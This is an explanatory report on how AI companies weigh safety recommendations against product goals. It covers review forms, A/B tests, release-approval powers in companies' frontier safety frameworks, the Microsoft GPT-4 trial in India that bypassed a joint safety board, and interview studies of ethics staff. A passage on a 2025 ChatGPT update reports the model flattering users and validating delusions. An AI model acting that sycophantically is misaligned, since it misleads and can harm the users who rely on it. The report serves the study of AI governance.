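# Which safety safeguards survive product decisions inside AI companies

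## How AI products are approved and how safeguards are lost

Companies that make AI products usually divide the work of releasing them. Some employees look for ways a product could hurt people and recommend safeguards, while others decide what the company releases and when. A safeguard, which engineers also call a "mitigation", is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from the product, such as a filter, a test, a default setting, a staffing rule or a delay. The people who recommend a safeguard seldom have authority over the product, so they have to persuade someone who does, and the safeguard can be changed or dropped in the process.

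Many companies call the work of recommending safeguards responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people do this work. In the early studies, it depended mostly on individual advocates who improvised. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, checklists and routine reviews. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching products. Developers of the most capable models also publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. With a major new model, they often publish a system card, a safety report that describes the tests, results and safeguards.

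### One feature, from proposal to release

Take an invented example. A company runs a popular chatbot, and one of its teams proposes a "morning check-in": the chatbot writes first each day and picks up something the user mentioned earlier, such as a job interview. A safety reviewer thinks lonely people may come to lean on it, and has five safeguards in mind:

- The feature stays off for users under 18.
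- Engineers train the model not to raise illness or self-harm unprompted.
- The chatbot stops after two unanswered messages.
- Clinicians test the feature for a month.
- A public page explains what the feature remembers and how the company tested it.

The product manager, the employee who decides what a product team builds, in what order and by what date, wants to release the check-in this quarter. Companies tend to reward fast releases. Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). The interview study *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) also found incentives tied to the financial gains from frequent new products. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies.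 Product teams at these companies planned in stretches of two weeks to three months, and safety work outside a team's formal goals was repeatedly postponed. A safeguard can be lost at this stage without any debate, because nobody writes it into the plan. One interviewee said that product teams sometimes withheld release dates from the safety staff, who then couldn't start early.

The safety review comes next, and it often begins with a form. At Microsoft, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees answer a few factual questions and software matches the product to a set of requirements. Uses that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights go to a separate "Sensitive Use" review. The level of review therefore depends heavily on the first answers. The check-in may get a light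 review if the product manager describes it as a notification, but not if she describes it as an emotional conversation.

Companies can also change how much influence the review has. At Meta, human reviewers used to approve updates before they reached billions of users. Allyn and Bond read leaked documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments and stop using human review by default. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

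The reviewer's good work is harder to show than the product manager's, because harms that were prevented can't be counted. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues contrasted this with being able to promise a 20% contribution to the team's main goal by the end of the quarter. Safety staff also need the product team's cooperation in the future, and the study found that they reduced their requests in advance to what they thought the team would accept. So the reviewer of the check-in guesses that a month with clinicians would never be approved and leaves it out of the request, which means that nobody has to reject it and no document mentions it.

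Testers then try to make the product misbehave. They want time and access to the version that users will get. Their findings can stop a release only if the company has agreed to a blocking evaluation, which is a test that a model must pass before release. Other tests only inform the decision. One applied scientist worked on a major launch at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist said the team was told that it had three months before shipping and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's team also could not get access that matched the real product and had to write scripts to scrape data from the product.

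Short deadlines favour quick patches. Training the model to be tactful about illness could take weeks, while a list of forbidden words takes an afternoon, so the product team adds the list to the check-in. The list then blocks a user's request for a reminder about a hospital appointment. Blocking a harmless request like this is called a false refusal, and enough of them give the team a fair reason to remove the list later. *Minimum Viable Ethics* reports a similar case from its interviews, in which a company rushed in a blocklist before public demonstrations and the blocklist broke other systems.

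After this the company runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Analysts usually compare the two groups on engagement metrics, which track how much people use a product, such as the share who return each day. Suppose 50,000 people get the check-in with the two-message limit and 50,000 get it without. If 40% of the first group return each day and 41% of the second, the gap is about three standard errors, too large to be explained by chance, and the analyst can report that the version without the limit clearly did better. Suppose also that the check-in seriously harms one user in 10,000, and that the limit would halve this. There would be about five such people in the group without the limit and two or three in the other. The company would first need a way to count them, and even then the difference could easily be due to chance.

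Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* recommends an explicit decision rule based on "success metrics", which the team hopes to improve, and "guardrail metrics", which it wants to keep from getting worse. But a guardrail metric helps only if someone acts on it. An interviewee whose team had built a fairness metric into the company's A/B testing system told Ahlawat and colleagues that getting it included "is one thing, having people take action on it is another". The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that keeps whatever changes raise its metrics may end up with a chatbot that is good at retaining users, even if nobody set out to build one.

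The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes New York Times reporting on a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in April 2025. Users had returned to this version more often in testing, and OpenAI launched it even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was untruthful or bad for them. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective.

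The launch decision comes last, and it matters who can veto a release. That power may come from a written rule or from others' reluctance to overrule a particular person. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), give the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. In the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, the product team generally made the final decision. At one of them, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team saw that function as an exciting selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

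Another common compromise was to require only the essential fixes before launch and spread the others over later releases. The executive who approves the check-in is accountable for both growth and lawsuits. She keeps the age limit because the lawyers want it, postpones the public page to the next version, and cuts the two-message limit, which lost the A/B test.

After release, other staff watch for problems. Workers at more than one company told Ahlawat and colleagues that some problems that made the news after a release had been known beforehand, but nobody had given them priority. During a crisis, the same workers had far more say over the product. In the invented case, a newspaper finds a user who received forty cheerful messages while in hospital, and the company restores the two-message limit within days. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update days after releasing it.

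This last stage has an incentive problem too. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at a 2024 workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

### Eight types of safeguard and five fates

The safeguards in this story conflict with different goals. A longer test delays the product manager's launch, a filter annoys some users, and a limit on messages lowers the team's measure of success. There is little reason to expect all safeguards to survive equally often, so it helps to separate them into eight types.

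| Type of safeguard | What it covers | In the morning check-in |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | Enough days or weeks to find problems and fix them before release | The month with clinicians |
| Blocking evaluations | Tests that the model must pass before release | No launch until the chatbot stops raising self-harm unprompted |
| Filters and refusals | Software that stops certain inputs or outputs, and requests the model declines | The list of forbidden words |
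| Changes to model behaviour that may reduce use | Less flattery, fewer prompts to continue, limits on contact | The two-message limit |
| Protections for minors and vulnerable users | Age limits, parental controls, special handling of people in crisis | Off for users under 18 |
| Security of testing and internal use | Control over what a model can reach while staff test it or use it themselves | Trials on invented conversations, cut off from real accounts |
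| Safety staff and computing | People to do the work and machines to run the tests | A reviewer with time for this feature |
| Public disclosure | System cards, incident reports, notices to users | The page on memory and testing |

The public knows least about how securely AI companies test models and use them internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers have become more open about public releases, but that outsiders know far less about how developers decide to start using a model internally.

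A recommendation can have one of five outcomes. It *ships intact* if users get the product with the safeguard as the safety staff proposed it, like the age limit in the example. It *ships weakened* if the company narrows it or substitutes something cheaper, as with the word list. It is *delayed* if the company releases the product first and schedules the safeguard for later, like the public page. (Delaying the product is itself a safeguard, of the first type.) It is *dropped* if the company releases the product without it and has no plan to add it, like the month with clinicians. It is *adopted only after harm* if the company adds it after people have been hurt or a failure has become public, like the two-message limit. A delayed safeguard easily becomes a dropped one when the next version gets new priorities, so the recorded outcome can depend on when someone checks.

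What happens to a recommendation doesn't show whether it was a good one. A reviewer can ask for too much, and a product team that narrows an overly broad filter may improve the product without making it less safe. Some safeguards do ship even though they make a product less useful or available to fewer people. While testing its first MAI image model, Microsoft made the filter for images of children stricter, accepting that it would wrongly block some harmless pictures. It also limited the first release of its health assistant to adults. Both examples come from Microsoft's own report, and companies naturally choose to report cases that went well.

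### Why the record is lopsided

Almost every source on these decisions is public because somebody had a reason to publish it. Staff leak documents when they are alarmed, and plaintiffs' lawyers submit the most damaging emails to courts. These documents are valuable because employees wrote them at the time for colleagues, but they make conflict look more common than it is. Resignations do too, because people whose recommendations are accepted have less reason to quit in protest. Two of Allyn and Bond's sources, both former Meta employees, withheld their names for fear of retaliation, so readers can't judge how close they were to the decision.

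Company documents, by contrast, tend to favor the company. Written rules set out who should decide, but a particular launch may not have followed them. A company also chooses which facts go into a postmortem, its own account of what went wrong after a failure, and it seldom has reason to publish one about a failure that nobody outside noticed.

Interviews avoid some of this, but the interviewees are volunteers. Ahlawat and colleagues recruited theirs through LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and referrals from earlier interviewees, and they did not seek out legal or policy teams. Many of the 26 also said they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions, which is a serious gap in a study of why safeguards are dropped. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most concerned older,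 predictive kinds of AI, and the reviewers call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports, a limitation that *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, acknowledges in its own results.

Three other kinds of evidence depend less on anyone's testimony. Outsiders can compare a published promise with the company's later conduct, though only if the promise was specific enough to tell whether the company broke it. They can measure how much computing a safeguard uses or how much it reduces use of the product, but this doesn't prove that either was the reason for a decision. They can also compare a product before and after a lawsuit or a new law, but companies change models, staff and prices in the same months, so it is hard to tell which change caused any difference.

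Nearly all of this evidence omits safeguards that were accepted without dispute. If a reviewer asks for an age limit and the product manager agrees, nobody leaks the exchange or remembers it in an interview two years later. Counting these cases could completely change our estimate of how often companies refuse safeguards. Ten known refusals mean that a company turned down at least a quarter of its safety staff's recommendations if they made 40, but the same ten are only 0.25% if they made 4,000. The newspaper stories would look alike in both cases.

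A fair comparison would therefore start from a full list of recommendations, including those the product team accepted without dispute, logged when staff first made them, before any bargaining. Each entry would need the type of safeguard, the harm it addressed, its expected cost, and what had happened to it by launch and some months later. Researchers would need the same list from several companies releasing similar products. Microsoft publishes a small part of this information. It counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. In its account of the release stage, Microsoft does not report how many ended in a change, a delay or a refusal. Even a complete log would omit the month with clinicians, because the reviewer gave up on it before asking.

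## Who can stop a release under company rules

The executive who approved the morning check-in could cut a safeguard because nobody else in the story had the authority to refuse. Developers of the most capable models have written rules about who approves a release. These rules grant four different powers, though journalists tend to call all of them vetoes.

Suppose a safety lead learns on a Thursday that a model due for release on Monday sometimes gives beginners real help with cyberattacks. She might have the power to:

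- *advise*, so that the decider receives her recommendation but may ignore it;
- *delay*, so that the launch waits until she has finished her tests, whether or not she likes the results;
- *block*, so that the launch can't happen without her agreement;
- *appeal*, so that she can take the decision over the decider's head, for example to the board.

A person can hold any of these powers without the others. A director may be able to reverse a launch decision yet learn of it only from news reports. The easiest way to tell which power someone has is to ask what they could do if the chief executive wanted to launch despite their objections.

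### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the launch would probably go ahead. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each major model and sends a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It can also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

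The safety lead could therefore do little more than advise. If the group asks for further tests, Appendix B does not require Leadership to wait for them. Leadership also picks the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, so a chief executive can drop a member who keeps objecting by not renewing her term. The only decision the group makes itself is whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

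The board outranks the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from Leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But Appendix B gives the advisory group no right to take a disagreement to the board, so the committee would learn of one only if it asked or somebody told it. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive material. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework, but overruling the advisory group doesn't count as one.

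Accounts of the committee's power differ. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), described it as having the final say over new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had deployed the week before. Appendix B gives the committee less power, because a launch doesn't wait for its signature. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 may partly explain the difference. At that time, the company agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee can therefore block a release, but only if it hears about the problem and steps in before the launch.

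The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever stepped in. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wanted outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do with the committee because it keeps any refusals confidential.

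To meet European law, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also has the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, it refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who decides on deployment, and under that appendix Leadership accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

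In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines on the safety documents it thinks a developer should prepare before continuing a major training run. Several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each document, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

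These powers are stronger than the advisory group's. One objector is enough for a block, and the pause is automatic, so no employee has to impose it on a superior. But they apply to training, and a trained model can still be released over the safety head's objection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers release. It divides the company's safeguards into three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public does. These safeguards add a way to block a release only if somebody can refuse to let a model move to the next stage and the chief executive can't overrule the refusal. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was giving four outside organizations access to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards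 and its monitoring, but even with good access, evaluators only advise.

OpenAI has also reorganized the staff who supply safety advice. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks. This matters even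 for a body that only advises, because a specialist may find it harder to write a report that delays her own team's model.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company published four new versions between February and May 2026, the latest being 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, decided together whether to release a model. They then informed the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it. The 2025 version also committed the company to a process for reporting noncompliance.

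Because the officer and the chief executive decide jointly, the officer can block a launch by refusing to agree, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But the officer is also the chief executive's colleague and depends on the company for staff and budget, so this power is probably most effective when the officer has a strong position in the company apart from the post. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in 2024.

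The Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect a majority of the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This check is indirect and too slow to stop a launch that is days away. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust some quicker tools. It can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. These measures keep the Trust better informed but don't let it stop a launch.

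The Trust can block a release in one situation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve when the decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal risk", the risk that a company adds to what already exists. If five rivals already sell models that give the same dangerous help, a sixth adds little. Requiring a second opinion makes sense because competition makes such arguments tempting. But the requirement depends on the reason given for a release, so whoever writes down that reason has much influence over whether it applies. A chief executive who argues that the total risk is acceptable would not trigger it. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument on three conditions: the change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's. These conditions do not include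 board approval.

People have doubted the Trust since it was made public. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one commenter argued that Anthropic's board already had enough legal power. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could dismiss the chief executive for the public's benefit and win in court, even if they expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as they had weighed shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. Anthropic's general counsel had apparently described a narrower power. The commenter took this as evidence that the Trust wouldn't be a meaningful check in practice, since directors who think the law restricts them are unlikely to test it.

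Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, but this doesn't give anyone the right to demand a pause.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organization METR, lists accountability as a common feature of companies' policies. METR uses the term to mean an intention to set up internal and external oversight. These intentions differ considerably in how specific they are.

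Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to giving a group inside the company the power to block a release. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a corporate governance body must find the safety argument adequate before general release. If the body makes no decision, the model is not generally released. But its members are Google insiders, and they would need courage to oppose Google's chief executive.

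The other three frameworks from 2025 put the decision closer to management. Microsoft left it to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, and Meta left it to a review by senior decision-makers. At both companies, these people are subordinate to the chief executive, who could overrule them. xAI planned to name "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk. A risk owner can be blamed if the risk comes about, but that doesn't give them the power to refuse a launch.

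### The GPT-4 trial in India

The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI is one of the oldest of these arrangements and has the best-documented failure. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the board, whose processes the two companies set up in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the process.

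In 2022, before the review, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users in India through its search engine, Bing. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in The New Yorker in April 2026, in an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the test bypassed the joint board, and Microsoft went ahead although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

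When The New York Times reported the episode in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that the tests had included an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The New Yorker also reported on what Altman had and hadn't told OpenAI's directors, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

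The joint board was supposed to approve any launch in advance, but Microsoft had a copy of the model and ran the search engine, so its engineers could start a trial without the board's approval. A bank avoids this problem by using software that blocks a large transfer until two people have entered their codes. A safety board could have the same protection if the software that releases a model to users required the board's approval. Otherwise, the board can block a launch only if the launching team remembers to ask and accepts the answer.

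### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

The India deployment came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent. She wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably" as the technology became more powerful.

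That concession makes her evidence more convincing, because it shows she was describing a breach of procedure without exaggerating it. Under cross-examination she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about another way to bypass the board. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that, in a video deposition, she said Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She testified that what he told her was false. This is one person's sworn memory of a conversation, in a case where both sides chose evidence that helped them. OpenAI responded more broadly to Musk that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control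 it, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported.

If Murati is right, the weak point was deciding which models need a review, because a reviewer can't veto a model that never reaches her. That would make the one binding power of OpenAI's advisory group, to decide whether the framework covers a doubtful case, more important than it looks. But this power would help only if someone treats the case as doubtful and brings it to the group.

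A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reversed itself within five days, after investors and employees pushed back. AI Productivity concludes that a board which can't remove the chief executive "isn't really governing". That goes a little too far, because the directors had not dismissed him to stop a particular launch, and reversing one release would cost investors much less than losing the chief executive. Still, the board's reversal may discourage directors from voting against a launch.

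The table sets these bodies side by side. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI it follows their 2025 frameworks.

| Body | Members | Advisory or binding | Who appoints or removes them | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders | Advisory, except on whether the framework covers an unclear case | Leadership, for one-year terms | Part of the GPT-4o review in 2024 |
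| OpenAI: chief executive or designee | One person | Binding unless the board or its committee steps in | The board | Routine launch decisions |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation, led by Zico Kolter | Binding if it steps in | The Foundation's board | Kolter declined to say |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Deployment Safety Board | Representatives of both companies | Review required before release | The two companies | Reviewed GPT-4, but not before the India trial |
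| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two executives | Binding, decided jointly (2025 version) | The board appoints the chief executive; the officer holds a company post | Routine launch decisions |
| Anthropic: board | Company directors | Binding; must approve releases that rest partly on marginal risk | The Trust can elect a majority | No known refusal of a release |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | Binding on marginal-risk releases and the choice of outside reviewers | The trustees choose their successors | Has elected directors; no known refusal of a release |
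| Google DeepMind: governance bodies | Google staff | Binding for models at dangerous capability levels | Google | No known refusal |
| Microsoft: executives for AI governance | Executives or delegates | Binding, below the chief executive | Microsoft | No known refusal |
| Meta: senior decision-makers | Managers | Binding, below the chief executive | Meta | No known refusal |
| xAI: risk owners | Staff assigned to a risk | Responsible for reducing it | xAI | No known refusal |

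### Should executives have the last word?

Most of these rules leave the decision with executives, and there are decent reasons for that. One is speed, since a committee could hold up every release, including a patch that closes a security hole. Another is that a chief executive sees more of the company. OpenAI's advisory group concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, while the chief executive also hears from lawyers, customers and the people who run the older model, which may be less safe than the one waiting for approval.

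Having one person decide also makes it clear who is accountable, because a committee can spread the blame so widely that no member feels responsible. The Next Web makes a related argument against separate risk teams, saying that colleagues can send them warnings and then forget about the problems, and that specialists who work alongside the engineers know the models better.

The argument from speed is a good reason to let somebody stop or fix a model quickly, but not to let one person decide to launch it quickly, since a two-day launch delay rarely hurts anyone outside the company. Rules can let any one of several people halt a model but require all of them to agree to a launch. OpenAI's September guidelines take roughly this form for training runs, which suggests that the company considers several vetoes workable.

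Outsiders can hold executives accountable only if they can see a record of who decided what. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions and to document the advisory group's recommendations internally, but it does not specifically promise to tell the public when Leadership has overruled the group. Even decisions in favor of caution can be anonymous. The Next Web noted that when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, the company didn't say who had made the decision.

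The person who sees across the whole company is also responsible for revenue, and so weighs a safety lead's doubts against a launch date that investors and customers are waiting for. More information doesn't remove that conflict. An outside director or trustee knows less about the product but has less to lose from a postponement.

Companies can reduce conflict over a release by agreeing beforehand on what to launch if safety tests go badly. An OpenAI representative told reporters that before the release of GPT-4o in 2024, the company's leaders had agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if anything alarming turned up in the safety tests. The Sun Journal carried this account, which comes from the company and concerns a launch that critics thought was rushed. But the idea is sound whoever makes the final decision. If a safety lead says a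 few days before launch that the new version isn't ready, the chief executive has to give up some quality but can still hold the launch event.

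## What safety and ethics staff say in interview studies

Most safety staff can only advise, so what they achieve depends on whom they can persuade. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of this, most of which used interviews.

### The review of 161 studies

The reviewers looked for peer-reviewed papers, published between 2018 and August 2025, based on questioning or observing people who work on AI in companies. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They left out papers that only presented a tool or only covered government or university developers. More than half of the papers they kept came out in 2023 and 2024.

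The interview papers averaged 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 papers and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how staff experience this work, but they have run only two controlled experiments and have hardly tested what would make it succeed.

The review contains evidence of progress. In the early papers, developers who tested for fairness (whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others) usually did so after a public embarrassment or because one colleague cared. Several studies since 2023 describe standing procedures, and in one study some developers had made fairness testing a habit. Companies have also created specialized jobs, such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets, although targets in the industry still mostly reward launches.

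Much of this comes from comparing different people at different companies in different years. One exception is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

More than 120 of the papers report that companies took safety seriously but did not give it the same priority as product goals. Staff describe teams that are too small, deadlines that product teams set without them, and leaders who resist safeguards that cost money or delay a launch.

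That count is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes papers that only mention the problem, and some of the papers may have interviewed people at the same few large companies. Almost any specialist in a big organization will also say that her work deserves more time and staff. The specific incidents interviewees describe are more convincing than this general complaint, and several appear below.

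More than 120 papers also report that people assigned to responsible AI work lack the expertise to do it well. In one 2022 study, some participants tried to remove bias from a model by deleting the data on people's sex. This often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex, so such a safeguard could ship unchanged without protecting anyone.

Startups find it harder than large companies to make room for safety and ethics work. A 2021 study found that people in small businesses understood why they should check their models for bias, but had little room to do it while they were struggling to keep the business alive. It is unclear whether this applies to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which have grown quickly but have far more money than an ordinary startup.

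The participants were mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review reports American participation inconsistently, as 130 of the 161 papers in one passage and about 38% of studies in another. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. They know the field well, but they are partly assessing their own work and their own employers, although the main finding is not favorable to those employers.

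### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

The older studies explain how safety work loses priority. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd traced the problem to ideas common in Silicon Valley: that technology can fix social problems, that the industry rewards merit, and that markets should decide. According to a summary by Ahlawat and colleagues, Rakova and colleagues (2021) found that the main obstacles were weak decision-making structures with no accountability and projects chosen haphazardly, mostly in reaction to events.

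Sanna Ali of Stanford University and three co-authors then studied what this looked like in daily work in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mainly current or former ethics staff at companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many others declined, often because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may be missing some of the people who had the most to report.

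Few interviewees met open hostility. Most said that product teams liked the idea of responsible AI but ran out of time for it. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and they often consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model. By then, almost any serious recommendation meant a delay. The staff could not require changes, and a former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would hold up a colleague's launch over an ethical problem. Interviewees who joined a project while it was still an idea reported much better experiences, since a product manager loses far less by changing a plan than by changing a finished product.

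Metrics added to the problem. One interviewee had interned at a company whose business depended on engagement. To add friction that would reduce harm, his team had to prove that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money. He never saw proof that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept the more engaging version. As with the two-message limit in the morning check-in, the lost engagement was easy to measure and the harm was not, partly because the company's data systems weren't built to detect harm.

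Companies reorganize teams often. The same intern had three bosses in three months. This hurts ethics staff more than most employees, because they can't give orders and depend on knowing whom to ask. After each reorganization, they have to find new allies.

A director at a large technology company also told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Replies from six acquaintances prove very little, but the surveys of product managers discussed next can test whether this lack of awareness is common.

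Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022, but later work confirms most of their findings. In studies from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues cite, staff still complained of unreasonable deadlines that left time only for superficial tests of bias. In a 2025 study described below, reorganizations still cut people off from experts.

Formal review has changed more. Only a few of Ali's interviewees worked under a compulsory review. When Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed staff between February and July 2023, some companies had several checkpoints before release, and product teams expected an AI review just as they expected a privacy review. Knowing that a review was coming made teams think about possible harms earlier. But these procedures didn't necessarily give the reviewers much power. The scientist whose team heard that its findings wouldn't matter worked at a company that had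 them.

### Measuring a harm is easier than fixing it

Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately about the practices that staff had established and the effect on products, and the answers differed a lot. Staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix may require the product team to drop a feature or delay a launch. A company can therefore run more tests and fill in more documents every year without changing its products much.

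Interviewees who lacked authority did not always want it. Some thought product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several others saw their role as providing information.

This division of work also limits what researchers can learn from interviews. Staff can report that they recommended a safeguard, but often not what the product team did with the recommendation. A researcher would need the product itself or the release records to find out whether the safeguard shipped, and would also need to compare how much harm occurred with and without it to find out whether it worked. None of the interview studies discussed here includes either check for a particular safeguard.

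In a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it could include an auditor who saw 50 recommendations adopted and one ignored.

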